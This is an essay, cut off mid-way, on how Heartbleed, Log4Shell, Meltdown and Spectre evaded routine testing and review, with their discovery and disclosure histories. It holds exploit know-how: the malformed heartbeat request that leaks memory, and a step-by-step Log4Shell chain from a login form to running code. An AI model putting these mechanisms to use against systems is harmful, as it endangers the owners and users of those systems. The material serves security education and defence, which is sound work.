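# Heartbleed, Log4Shell, Meltdown and Spectre: why long-hidden security flaws escaped testing, and what that suggests for AI systems

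## The four flaws, and how software and processors are checked

Heartbleed, Log4Shell, Meltdown and Spectre are security flaws in some of the world's most widely used software and hardware. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Log4Shell was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. Meltdown and Spectre are in processors, the chips that run the programs on a computer or phone.

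All three kinds of product were very widely used. In April 2014 the web servers Apache and nginx, which commonly rely on OpenSSL, together ran over 66% of active websites, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, the site on which the Finnish security firm Codenomicon described the flaw. Not all of those websites ran an affected version. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, put the number of devices that Log4Shell might have affected in the hundreds of millions. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) put the number for Spectre in the billions.

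The mechanisms have little in common. OpenSSL did not check a length stated by the other side of a connection. Log4j could treat a piece of logged text as an instruction to fetch and run code. Processors leaked secrets through traces of work they had started and then discarded. But in each case, the flaw remained for years even though engineers had checked the product by the usual methods and many people used it daily.

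### Basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system break a security rule. A web shop that shows one customer another customer's address has a vulnerability, while a shop that shows the wrong opening hours has an ordinary bug.

Security researchers distinguish a *class* of flaw, which recurs in many places for the same underlying reason, from an *instance*, which is one occurrence of it. Heartbleed is an instance of the class "out-of-bounds read", in which a program reads past the end of the block of memory it should stay inside. Its entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), gives the number CVE-2014-0160 for the instance and CWE-125 for the class. A repair usually removes one instance and leaves the rest of the class untouched. The distinction is less clear for the processor flaws, because their discoverers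 had found a new class. Kocher and colleagues presented Spectre as a class from the start, and Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reported in *Meltdown*, a magazine account of that attack, that many other flaws of the same family had followed.

An *exploit* is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into an actual breach. Horn (2018), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, described a Spectre exploit that ran with an ordinary user's rights on an Intel machine. It read the memory of the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, at around 2,000 bytes a second. Researchers call such a demonstration a *proof of concept*.

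A *latent flaw* is a flaw in a system already in use that has not yet caused a failure anyone noticed. A flaw stays latent even if attackers exploit it, as long as nobody notices. Log4Shell was latent from 2013, when the Log4j team accepted the feature that contained it, until an engineer reported it in November 2021.

The *input distribution* is how often each input occurs in a given setting, such as ordinary use or a test suite. Ordinary browsers and servers state the length of their messages correctly, so messages with a false length are almost absent from everyday traffic, but an attacker can choose to send only such messages.

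A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a test run failed. If the oracle detects only crashes, a program that sends another user's password to a stranger without crashing passes the test. To expose a flaw, a test therefore needs both an input that triggers it and an oracle that treats the result as a failure.

### Kinds of checking

*Functional tests* check whether a program does what it should. A tester, or more often a script, supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, the right password should open the account and a wrong one should not. Programmers mostly base these inputs on what they expect users to do, and large projects rerun thousands of such tests after every change, mainly to find out whether the change broke something that used to work. Functional tests are good at detecting missing behavior but much worse at detecting extra behavior,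 because a test passes if the output is as expected, whatever else the program did.

In *code review*, a second programmer reads a change before it is added to the product, looking for mistakes in the logic, unclear code and departures from the project's conventions. Reviewers don't run the code, so in principle they can find a flaw that only a rare input would trigger, but they are limited by their attention and by the questions they think to ask. The Log4j team reviewed the feature behind Log4Shell before accepting it, and the Cyber Safety Review Board later listed the project's procedure for vetting, testing and approving code among the things that had gone right.

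*Static analysis* uses a tool to examine code without running it. The tool's makers write rules for suspicious patterns, such as using a number from the network to decide how much memory to copy without first checking that number against a limit. The tool covers paths through the code that no test takes. But it can only approximate what the code will do when it runs, so it raises false alarms, and when its makers tune it to raise fewer, it also misses some real flaws.

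A *fuzzer* mutates valid inputs, feeds the program huge numbers of the results and watches for failures, usually crashes. Many fuzzers keep any mutated input that reaches a new part of the code and mutate it further, so they get deeper into the program over time. Nobody has to state the right answer for each input, which makes fuzzing easy to do on a large scale. It also leaves the fuzzer with a crude oracle, since a program that reads a little beyond its block of memory often carries on normally. *Sanitizers*, which programmers build into a test copy of the program, improve the oracle by stopping the program when, for example, it reads outside a memory block. A fuzzer with a sanitizer looks for the kinds of error that the sanitizer recognises, which do not include a feature that works as its designers meant but should never have been offered to strangers.

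In a *security audit*, specialists examine a system as an attacker would. They ask what an outsider can send, what is worth stealing, and which assumptions protect it. Then they read code, run tools and write exploits to test their suspicions. An audit can find design flaws as well as coding mistakes, and it can find dangers that arise only when two sound components are combined. But skilled auditors are scarce and expensive. Volunteers maintain Log4j, and the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the volunteer-based open source community lacks the resources to have experts audit its code.

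Processor makers check a chip against its *architecture*, the behavior that programs can rely on. Lipp and colleagues describe the architecture as a state, mostly the contents of memory and of the processor's registers (its small internal stores), and a set of instructions that operate on that state. The *microarchitecture* is the internal machinery that implements the architecture. It includes the caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, and has its own state that programs do not see directly. In *verification*, engineers run enormous numbers of instruction sequences through a model of the chip and compare the resulting registers and memory with what the architecture prescribes. For some parts of the design, they prove mathematically that the two match.

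A processor may work internally in any order, so long as its visible results match the expected ones. The comparison normally leaves out how long an instruction takes, because a new chip should be faster than the old one. By this standard, Meltdown and Spectre were hardly malfunctions. Horn published the vendors' replies to his team's report. Intel replied that susceptibility to the attacks did not mean a processor was working outside its "intended functional specification", and Arm likewise described the speculation in its processors as working as intended.

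### Ages, discoverers and effects

The four flaws differ widely in how long they lasted and in what an attacker could do with them.

| Flaw | Where it sat | Introduced | Public | Age when public | Who reported it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | OpenSSL, versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f | Code December 2011, release 14 March 2012 | 7 April 2014 | About 2 years | Neel Mehta of Google Security; independently, engineers at Codenomicon | Anyone who could connect could read up to 64 KB of memory per request, again and again, including passwords and secret keys |
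| Log4Shell | Log4j, version 2 | 18 July 2013 | 9 December 2021 | About 8 years | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud | Anyone who could get text into a log could run their own code on the machine |
| Meltdown | Most Intel processors, some Arm and IBM ones | Possibly 1995; shown on designs from 2010 on | 3 January 2018 | Up to about 22 years | Three teams, including Horn's | An ordinary program could read the kernel's memory, and through it other programs' data |
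| Spectre | Intel, AMD and Arm processors | 1990s, with no exact date | 3 January 2018 | Roughly 20 years | Horn; Paul Kocher with colleagues | A program could trick another into leaking its memory, and a script on a web page could read the browser's |

Only the processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, stayed hidden for anything close to decades. Heartbleed reached users in a March 2012 release and became public a little over two years later. The Log4j team accepted the faulty feature in 2013 and made version 2 generally available in 2014, so Log4Shell was seven or eight years old when it became public, depending on which date is used.

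Even for the processors, "decades" is partly an inference. The researchers' site, *Meltdown and Spectre*, dates Meltdown to 1995 because effectively every Intel processor since then, apart from Itanium and the early Atom chips, uses out-of-order execution, which means it runs instructions as soon as it can rather than strictly in program order. The researchers had tested the attack only on generations released from 2011 on, and the original paper, *Meltdown* (2018), claims success on Intel designs since at least 2010. The date for Spectre is even vaguer. *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement* (Dubois, 2018), an article for an electronics site, places both flaws in the 1990s without naming a first chip. The 1995 date is a reasonable inference, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration on a chip from that year.

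There is another reason to be careful with the larger number. Meltdown and Spectre both depend on a *side channel*, which leaks information through effects such as timing instead of through a program's output. Kocher and colleagues say side-channel attacks were introduced in the late 1990s. An engineer checking a design in 1995 would have had to anticipate a kind of attack that researchers had barely begun to describe, whereas out-of-bounds reads were already familiar when one was added to OpenSSL in 2011.

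In all four cases, the first known report came from someone examining the product rather than from the victim of an attack. OpenSSL (2014) credited Mehta in the advisory that announced the Heartbleed fix. Codenomicon's engineers found the same flaw while improving a feature of their security testing tool, and Eronen (2014), writing from the Finnish side of the coordination, confirmed that they had found it independently. The Alibaba Cloud engineer emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021, with a pointer to the vulnerable code and a proof of concept. Horn's team reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, seven months before the public heard of it, and reported Meltdown later.

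The mistake is understandable because attacks followed the announcements so closely. Scans for Heartbleed began within 22 hours of its disclosure. Apache rushed out its Log4j fix after a Chinese security firm had posted about the flaw and people on Twitter were already reporting exploitation. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw.

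The evidence on whether anyone secretly used the flaws before they were disclosed is uneven, and it is best for Log4Shell. The earliest exploitation the Cyber Safety Review Board could find began on 1 December 2021, a week after the engineer's report. The company that observed it thought it looked like tests of the engineer's own proof of concept. The Board examined both classified and public information and found no other use before the disclosure.

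There is less evidence about whether Heartbleed was exploited before it became public. BetaNews' *Heartbleed bug not exploited before disclosure* (2014) reports that academics at several US universities found no attempts in traffic recorded at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal scientific computing centre and a decoy server on Amazon's network. The search doesn't fully support the headline, because the full recordings started in November 2013, about twenty months after the flawed version's release, and three sites can rule out indiscriminate mass scanning far better than an attack on a few chosen targets. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, examined two server logs that seemed to show Heartbleed attacks months before the disclosure. EFF found one "much more troubling" than the other, which was possibly a false positive because a known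 security firm's scanning software could have produced the pattern.

The researchers behind Meltdown and Spectre write on their website that they "don't know" whether anyone had already abused the flaws, and that the attacks leave no traces in traditional log files. Codenomicon gave the same answer for Heartbleed in 2014, for much the same reason. It is well established that researchers reported all four flaws, but much less certain that nobody else had found these three first.

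People who worked on OpenSSL and Log4j could use functional tests, code review, static analysis, fuzzing and security audits, and chip makers had verified their processors for as long as Meltdown and Spectre existed. Which of these checks could have exposed each flaw, and why did none do so in the years before someone reported it?

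## Heartbleed: a missing length check in OpenSSL

Heartbleed happened because OpenSSL's programmers left out one comparison. OpenSSL is a library that implements TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts traffic for "https" web addresses, and DTLS, a variant for channels that can lose messages. In 2012 the library gained an optional feature for both protocols, the *heartbeat*, and the missing comparison belonged in the code that answers heartbeats.

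### How the flaw works

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), known as RFC 6520, specified the heartbeat feature. A heartbeat lets one side of a quiet connection check whether the other side is still there. Before it existed, a DTLS program could usually learn this only by renegotiating the connection, which takes much more work. The side that is checking sends a request containing arbitrary data, and the other side must return an exact copy of that data.

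A heartbeat message consists of a type, a length, the data (the *payload*) and some random padding, which the receiver ignores. The table compares a normal request with an attacker's. The word and the number in it come from *The Anatomy of a Heartbleed*, an article by ForAllSecure, which sells fuzzing tools.

| Part of the message | Size under the standard | Honest request | Attacker's request |
|---|---|---|---|
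| Type | 1 byte | "request" | "request" |
| Claimed payload length | 2 bytes | 4 | 500 |
| Payload | As long as claimed | bird | bird |
| Padding | At least 16 bytes | 16 bytes | None |
| Bytes actually sent | | 23 | 7 |

TLS carries every message in an outer wrapper, the *record*, and the receiver knows how many bytes arrived in it. The heartbeat message also contains a payload length, but this is only the sender's claim. The receiver needs it to find where the payload ends, because the message does not state how much padding follows.

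Leaf SR (2014), a security research firm, reproduced the function that answered TLS heartbeats in OpenSSL 1.0.1c. The function reads the type and the claimed length, then reserves memory for the reply: 1 byte for the type, 2 for the length, the claimed number for the payload and 16 for padding. With the attacker's claim of 500 bytes, that makes 519. The function then copies the claimed number of bytes into the reply, starting at the beginning of the payload, adds the padding and sends it. It never checks the claimed length against the size of the record, so the attacker receives "bird" and the 496 bytes that followed it in the server's memory.

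Those bytes are often left over from something the server did a moment earlier. The programmer Ted Unangst reports in *heartbleed vs malloc.conf* that "even casual testing" turned up web headers and the contents of forms. Wiping memory did not always prevent such leaks. The mail server Postfix always wipes memory before releasing it, but an attacker could still retrieve fragments of emails because OpenSSL kept the plain text of earlier packets (Dukhovni, 2014, *Heartbleed and malloc*).

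Two bytes can hold any number up to 65,535, so a single request could return almost 64 KB, about four times what the standard permits. Seggelmann and colleagues limited a whole heartbeat message to 16,384 bytes, which leaves at most 16,365 bytes for the payload when the other parts are at their minimum size. Even a check against that limit alone would have cut the largest leak by three quarters. OpenSSL also warned in its advisory that an attacker could read the memory of a connected client as well as that of a server, so a malicious website could attack its visitors.

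The fix adds 1, 2 and 16 bytes for the other parts of the message to the claimed length, and discards the message if the total is greater than the size of the record. A valid request for "bird" totals 23 bytes, which matches the record. The attacker's request totals 519 bytes but its record contains only 7, so the server ignores it. The function already had access to the record's size, and a few lines before the copy it passed that size to an optional routine that lets programs inspect incoming messages. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) also repairs the separate function for DTLS, which lacked the same check.

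RFC 6520, the heartbeat standard, limits messages to 16,384 bytes and requires the receiver to silently discard any message whose claimed payload length is too large. OpenSSL broke the second rule. ForAllSecure's article puts some of the blame on the standard, wrongly describing it as having no upper bound on the payload.

### Why nothing exposed it

A functional test of this feature sends a heartbeat request containing some data and checks that the same data comes back. OpenSSL passes because the flawed code and the repaired code handle a request with a correct length in exactly the same way. The missing check matters only when the claimed length is too large, which almost never happens in ordinary traffic, so normal use could have continued for another ten years without producing a wrong reply.

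There was little heartbeat traffic in any case. The day after the disclosure, Unangst described the feature as one that "you've never used or even heard about". Ordinary TLS had little need of it, since it runs on connections that already have a slower way to check whether the other side is still there. Salz (2016), in *XXX_process_heartbeat() not checking return value of OPENSSL_malloc()*, mentions that OpenSSL by then offered heartbeats for DTLS only. Heavier use might have led to an accidental discovery, for example if another company's client had miscalculated the length and its programmers had wondered about the strange reply. But servers were exposed even if their owners had never heard of the feature, because OpenSSL answered anyone's heartbeats unless whoever compiled it had switched them off.

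The over-read also caused no crash. Operating systems stop a program when it touches memory that does not belong to it, and here the program mostly read its own. The copy could not overflow its destination, because the function had used the same false number to decide how much memory to reserve for the reply. Unangst tried to provoke a crash with guard pages, which are off-limits areas that a cautious system places next to a program's data, but failed. He suspected that OpenSSL's buffers for incoming data were too large. The code that Leaf SR printed fits his suspicion, at least for small requests, because OpenSSL made each buffer big enough for the largest packet the protocol allows. A reply of 500 bytes might then come entirely from inside the buffer, from the remains of earlier and longer messages, and a tool that watches the edges of memory blocks would not detect the over-read.

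The fourth reason is more controversial. Programs normally get memory from a standard *allocator* and return it after use. A security-minded allocator can overwrite returned memory with junk or make it unreadable, which tends to expose hidden mistakes. OpenSSL's developers had at some point found the standard allocator slow, so the library kept used connection buffers on a private list (a *freelist*) and reused them without returning them to the allocator. This meant a security-minded allocator could not apply its protections to those buffers. OpenBSD, a project that maintains a security-focused operating system, argued in a slide that this arrangement could not have been better designed to make such an attack hard to detect. It listed its own allocator, the memory checker Valgrind and the static-analysis tool Coverity among the tools that had failed to detect the problem.

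Others thought this went too far. In the discussion *Heartbleed and malloc*, Reinhold (2014) read the code and concluded that the heartbeat function did not use the freelist at all. Salz (2014), an engineer at the internet company Akamai, agreed. They were right about the memory for the reply, which the function got in the ordinary way. But the leaked bytes came from the incoming side, and Leaf SR's listing shows that OpenSSL did keep its incoming buffers on the freelist. Dukhovni argued in the same discussion that the criticism had been too harsh, but that the private pool did put some of OpenSSL's memory out of reach of the allocator's security options. Leaf SR argued that OpenSSL would have leaked even without its freelist, in a post that Neel Mehta of Google checked before publication.

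So the freelist did not cause Heartbleed, but it probably made the flaw harder to see for anyone testing with a strict allocator. Such a tester would first have run into another problem, because some connections failed when Unangst switched the freelist off. His *analysis of openssl freelist reuse* explains that OpenSSL sometimes released a buffer before it had finished reading from it, which had worked only because the freelist returned the same buffer a moment later. He thought that testing with any normal allocator would have revealed this second bug at once. He later learned that someone had reported it to the project four years earlier.

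The allocator, though, matters only to a tester who has already sent a false length, and there is no record of a tester doing that to OpenSSL before April 2014. Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, written afterward, considers which techniques could have caught the flaw.

### Two reviews and a release

Specialists reviewed the standard for the heartbeat feature before the feature was added to OpenSSL. A member of the security directorate of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, reviewed the draft in October 2011, according to a mailing-list record (IETF, 2011). Seggelmann and colleagues thanked several people for comments, including Adam Langley, the Google engineer who later helped to prepare the Heartbleed fix. These reviewers had no reason to object to the draft on this point, since the final text contains the right rule and the mistake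 was made when someone turned that text into code.

Robin Seggelmann, the first author of the heartbeat standard, was then at Münster University of Applied Sciences. He sent his code to OpenSSL, and Henson (2011), in *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, added it on 31 December 2011 with a note listing himself ("steve") as the reviewer. Seggelmann later told Grubb, in *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*, that he had failed to validate a variable containing a length and that the reviewer had apparently not noticed either. He called the error "quite trivial". Some people suspected sabotage, but he denied it and pointed out that he had previously fixed bugs in OpenSSL. The public record gives no reason to doubt him, and programmers often forget checks they know about.

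On 27 February 2012, Henson accepted a second contribution from Seggelmann, *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support* (Henson, 2012). Padding comes straight after the payload in the message, so both men were working right next to the problem. The change did not add the missing comparison, and version 1.0.1 went out to users without it on 14 March.

Stephen Henson, who reviewed the code, had been with the project since it was founded and had contributed more changes than anyone else "by a wide margin", according to OpenSSL's *Steve Henson* (2017), so it is hard to blame the missed bug on a careless choice of reviewer. He was the only member of the team who worked on OpenSSL full time, and the library had about half a million lines of code. The commit record doesn't show how long he spent on the heartbeat code or what he was looking for.

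OpenSSL was also short of money. The best-known figure, around $2,000 a year, covers only donations, which were a small part of the project's income. An essay in ACM Queue repeated the figure from a newspaper report and calculated that it would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. The project's foundation lived mostly on contract work for companies, and its yearly revenue had never exceeded $1 million. Nearly all the contracts paid for specific features, support or government certification. Hardly any paid for reviewing existing code, which might have found Heartbleed. After the bug was disclosed, the Linux Foundation collected money from large organisations and paid for a security audit and two full-time developers for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023).

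More money would have paid for more people to review the code, but they might still have missed the flaw. The project's most experienced developer had missed it, and large companies and government agencies with far greater resources were using the same code without reporting anything.

### Two discoveries within two weeks

Neel Mehta found the flaw by reading through OpenSSL's TLS code line by line, a laborious audit he described in his first interview on the subject, with Gray and Boileau, in *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*. A press report of the interview, which survives in Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), gives his reasons. Researchers had just found serious flaws in two other TLS implementations, Apple's (GoToFail, in February 2014) and the GnuTLS library (in March). Mehta sensed that such discoveries were accelerating and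 wanted to know what state the other implementations were in.

Codenomicon's engineers found Heartbleed by testing OpenSSL, not by reading its code. The company sold a test suite that sends unusual and malformed messages to a program, and Antti Karjalainen and Riku Hietamäki were working on a new feature, Safeguard, to detect kinds of vulnerability that the suite could not previously detect. Karjalainen told Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* that he had just added support for heartbeats when one test case produced an "unusually large" response. The two men wrote a second test to see whether the server was leaking memory, and it returned as much as they asked for. The next day a colleague, Marko Laakso, found that the company's own server was leaking its private keys, which an attacker could use to impersonate it.

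ForAllSecure's article describes both teams as fuzzing OpenSSL, and so presents Heartbleed as two successes for fuzzing. That can't be right about Mehta, because the same article quotes his remark about reading the code line by line. It is a fair description of Codenomicon, but mutated messages alone would not have been enough, because the server kept running normally after it had sent its secrets. Codenomicon's engineers also checked the server's replies, which gave them a better test oracle than a crash.

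Mehta and Codenomicon each did something that the 2011 review, as far as anyone can tell, did not. Mehta was looking for security flaws in code already in use, whereas Henson was deciding whether to accept a new feature. Codenomicon's tool sent a false length, which no normal client would do. Neither needed much to find Heartbleed, and what they needed had been available throughout the two years. Leaf SR's post fairly cautions that, although the bug was not especially complex, every bug is easy to spot once somebody has pointed to it.

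Two teams found the flaw at almost the same time, probably partly by coincidence. The Sydney Morning Herald reconstructed the dates from mailing lists and interviews, and bennyboy64 summarised the result on the technology forum Slashdot in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*. Google found the flaw on or before 21 March and told OpenSSL on 1 April. Codenomicon found it late on 3 April, Pacific time. Mehta attributed the timing to a "critical mass" of flaws in TLS software and to the greater importance of encryption after Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance. This explains his audit well, but it doesn't obviously explain Codenomicon's discovery, which Karjalainen said came from a routine extension of a product.

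The second discovery brought the announcement forward. Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com on 5 April, according to the domain record posted to a security mailing list in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Solar Designer, 2014). Henson committed the fix shortly before midnight the same day. OpenSSL and the Linux company Red Hat had been preparing a coordinated release, and a participant in the mailing list hosted by Openwall (2014) understood that it was still two days away when OpenSSL heard of the other report. The reasoning was that if two groups had found the flaw, criminals might well have it too. OpenSSL published on 7 April. Critics quoted in Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* thought Google had already waited too long to tell the project.

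### Who had read the code?

The code containing Heartbleed was public from the day Henson added it, which makes the bug an awkward case for the claim that open source software is safer because anyone can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond gave this claim its best-known form in the 1990s when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and defenders of open source have long made the same argument.

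Seggelmann knew that the sender of a heartbeat message could lie about its length, because his own standard told receivers what to do in that case, but he forgot to handle it when he wrote the code. Henson read the code and missed the omission. After them, the first person known to have read the code and considered a false length was Mehta, more than two years later.

The commentary in April 2014 was mostly about how few people had read OpenSSL's code. Virus Bulletin's *A week of Heartbleed* (2014) observed that anyone could look at the code and "barely anyone did". Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, thought that no one had taken the time to review it after its release, and Seggelmann complained in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) that too few people were scrutinising the library. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2014) was exasperated that a flaw in a patch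 with a length field in plain view had gone unnoticed for three years, by his rounding, and that it had taken one of the best people in the field to find it.

Researchers had published papers on OpenSSL and reported flaws in it for years, and any of them would have been proud to find Heartbleed. But they chose which parts to read, and a keep-alive message that hardly anyone used was an unpromising place to look for a break in the encryption. This function could therefore have had almost no readers even though the library had many.

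Access to the source code helped in one of the two discoveries. Mehta could audit OpenSSL because its code was public, and outsiders such as Unangst and Leaf SR could analyze the flaw within days. Codenomicon's method needed only a running server and would have worked just as well on a closed product. Heartbleed shows that we can't assume somebody has checked open code just because anyone may. Reading the code also achieves little if nobody acts on the result, as the four-year-old report of Unangst's second bug suggests.

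The size of OpenSSL's community is a poor guide to how many people check each change. Ericson, in *State of the OpenSSL community*, counted 1,288 people who had written changes to the library by 2025, but only 19 with the right to add them. Mehta expected similar flaws in other shared components, and said bugs might have gone unnoticed for years in Zlib, which compresses data, and libjpeg, which handles images.

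GnuTLS, the library whose own flaw had helped prompt Mehta's work, had implemented the same heartbeat standard and did compare the claimed length with the bytes received. The comparison was slightly wrong because it omitted the 16 bytes of padding. A false length could therefore return some of the message's own padding but nothing beyond the message, so attackers could not exploit the error. By 11 April, four days after the Heartbleed advisory, people were examining other libraries' heartbeat code in detail, and Dettman (2014) was already discussing the correction in *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)*.

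## Log4Shell: logged text that could load code

OpenSSL's heartbeat code violated the heartbeat standard, so a careful comparison of the two could have exposed Heartbleed. Comparing Log4j with its documentation would not have exposed Log4Shell, because Log4j did what the documentation described. A Java program sends Log4j text such as "login failed for user anna", and Log4j adds details like the time and writes the result to a file. Log4j could also fill in values within that text, including by fetching an object from another computer, which could involve running code from there. An attacker who controlled part of the text could therefore make Log4j fetch an object from a computer of their choice.

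### Three documented features

*Lookups* are placeholders that Log4j replaces with a value. Each is written as a dollar sign followed by a prefix and a name in braces. According to Apache's manual, Log4j uses the prefix to find the registered component that supplies the value. Log4j replaced lookups in its configuration files and also in the messages that programs logged. *Only allow lookups in message, not in parameters*, an entry in Apache's issue tracker, gives a harmless example. When a user registers as "${java:os}" and a program logs the name, the log shows "Mac OS X 10.16, architecture: x86_64-64" instead.

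*JNDI*, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, is a standard part of Java that finds things by name. Companies keep records such as user accounts in different directory services, and JNDI gives programs a single way to query them. In July 2013, Woonsan Ko requested a JNDI lookup for Log4j in *JNDI Lookup plugin support*. He wanted each web application to have its own log file, and Log4j could use JNDI to identify which application a message came from. Ko asked for the lookup "in the configuration", which administrators write and outsiders normally cannot change, but Log4j also made the lookup available in logged messages.

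JNDI uses *references* for Java objects that are too large or otherwise unsuitable to store in a directory. As Muñoz and Mirosh explain in *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*, the directory can store a description of how to rebuild the object. That description can name a *factory*, a piece of code that builds the object, and an address from which Java can download the factory and then run it. In the Java versions they studied in 2016, no setting switched off this kind of download, and Java did not require a security manager, its mechanism for restricting what code may do.

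### From a web form to running code

Suppose an attacker types a lookup expression into the user name box of a login page. The expression has the JNDI prefix followed by the full address of a directory server the attacker runs.

1. The login fails, and the application logs a message containing the user name so that administrators can investigate later.
2. Log4j finds the expression in the message and passes the address to JNDI.
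3. JNDI connects to the attacker's server. The application's owner may have configured JNDI to use a trusted server, but a full address overrides that setting.
4. The attacker's server answers with a reference that names a factory and the address where Java can download it.
5. Java downloads the factory and runs it. The attacker's code now has the same rights as the application, so it can read whatever the application can read.

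The attacker needs no account, because the application logs the name when the login fails. Other logged text would work too, such as a search term or the text a browser sends to identify itself. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0, because an attack was simple and required no special rights and no action by a user.

Oracle, which maintains Java, later made the fifth step harder. According to CodeProject's *Exploiting JNDI Injections in Java 2*, an update to Java 8 restricted downloads through one type of directory service, and another update two years later did the same for LDAP, the type most closely associated with Log4Shell. Log4j remained unsafe because an attacker could still try to misuse code that the application already contained.

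### Why the tests passed

Log4j had a test for the JNDI lookup. The test is among the files changed by Goers's patch of 11 December 2021, *File disable-jndi-by-default.patch of Package log4j.22206* (Goers, 2021). A functional test of a lookup typically stores a value, requests it by name and checks that the same value comes back. The JNDI lookup could pass such a test every time, because it was designed to find stored values.

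The other checks had little to detect either, because an attack did not need to crash the program or make it read the wrong memory. A test could have exposed the flaw only by putting a JNDI expression in an ordinary message and treating the resulting connection to another computer as a failure, and a programmer who thought of writing that test would already have understood the problem.

Unlike with Heartbleed, users noticed part of the problem. In Apache's *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, a user complained that Log4j was altering the text he logged. Apache Camel, another Java library, used the same dollar-and-braces notation for other purposes, so Log4j tried to interpret Camel's text and reported errors. The user pointed out that nobody knew which strings Log4j would interpret, and suggested a switch to disable all lookups, probably with "off" as the default.

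The project marked the complaint as critical, but everyone involved treated it as a compatibility problem. Version 2.7 let administrators turn off lookups in messages by adding an option to each pattern that formats log lines. In *Add property to disable message pattern converter lookups*, Kozak then asked for a single switch for the whole program, which version 2.10.0 added. Both settings were optional, so Log4j kept expanding lookups in messages for anyone who did not know about the settings. If the developers had adopted the default the user suggested, they would have closed the main route for Log4Shell by accident.

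Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive code audit might have. This is plausible for the tools commonly used in 2013. A fuzzer would have had to produce the exact notation and a suitable address, and it would not have treated an outgoing connection as a failure unless someone had configured it to. Fuzzing tools have since gained detectors for this. A static analysis tool examining Log4j alone could not determine whether the text came from an untrusted source, and one examining an application would have had to trace the text into Log4j and out again to JNDI.

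Each of the three features was tolerable as long as certain conditions held elsewhere in the system. Downloading a factory is acceptable if only trusted people choose the address, and the JNDI lookup met that condition when administrators used it in configuration files. Expanding messages was mostly a nuisance when the lookups returned dates or the name of an operating system. So each feature's developers could judge it reasonable without considering what the other two did. Apache now publishes a threat model for the project, setting out its assumptions about where data comes from and how far logging software can trust it.

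The parts themselves had faults. Log4j's own developers later criticised message lookups for reasons unrelated to security, and Oracle's restrictions suggest that it came to regard unrestricted downloads as a mistake. But the parts matched their documentation, which is what a functional test can check.

### The warning in 2016

On 3 August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh, security researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), described the dangerous half of Log4Shell in a talk at Black Hat USA, a major security conference. The Alibaba Cloud engineer's report came more than five years later.

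Their work began with an attack from the previous year, in which malware made Java look up a name on the attacker's server. This bypassed the prompt that asks people whether to run a Java program embedded in a web page. Muñoz and Mirosh realised that the same trick could work against web servers, and named the class of vulnerability *JNDI injection*. An attacker who controls the name that a program passes to a JNDI lookup can run their own code on the machine that performs the lookup.

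The researchers found a real case in EclipseLink, a database library built on code that Oracle had contributed. One of its web services took a directory name from the body of a request and passed it directly to JNDI. The researchers reported this on 7 June 2016. The developers sent a first patch two weeks later, and the researchers replied the next day that attackers could get around it. The final patch followed in July.

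The talk also covered a related attack, in which someone plants a malicious reference in a company's own directory and waits for an application to read it. Spring Security, a popular login library, was open to this, but its developers accepted the risk, reasoning that an attacker who controlled the directory of users had already done serious damage. Apache's directory project instead responded to this JNDI attack in 2016 by removing a small component from its website, while another Apache project was distributing Log4j.

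Muñoz and Mirosh advised companies never to pass untrusted data to a JNDI lookup and to search for such cases with static analysis. They also suggested that security testers fuzz web applications with JNDI payloads. Their paper does not mention Log4j, but Log4j did what they warned against whenever an application logged untrusted text. A week after the conference, eWeek's *HPE Warns of JNDI Java Injection Flaws* (2016) described the warning to general technology readers. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists three other public presentations or papers, from 2015, 2017 and 2019, that raised concerns about JNDI or the techniques used to exploit it.

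Part of the reason the warning did not reach Log4j is that Grobmeier, a member of the Log4j team, had not heard of Black Hat until Log4Shell became public, as he writes in *The long history of log4j* (2025). He thinks the team might have caught the flaw if it had followed the talk.

It is less certain why security researchers did not make the connection, but how they searched probably mattered. In the EclipseLink case, the flaw was visible in the code, since the program read a name from a request and then called JNDI with it. An application that used Log4j contained only a harmless-looking call to write a log message. To see the danger, a researcher had to know that Log4j interprets messages and that one of its lookups uses JNDI. The testing advice could also easily miss the flaw, because Log4j acted only on addresses inside its own notation. If a tester typed a bare directory address into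 a form, Log4j would record it as ordinary text.

### The report and the repairs

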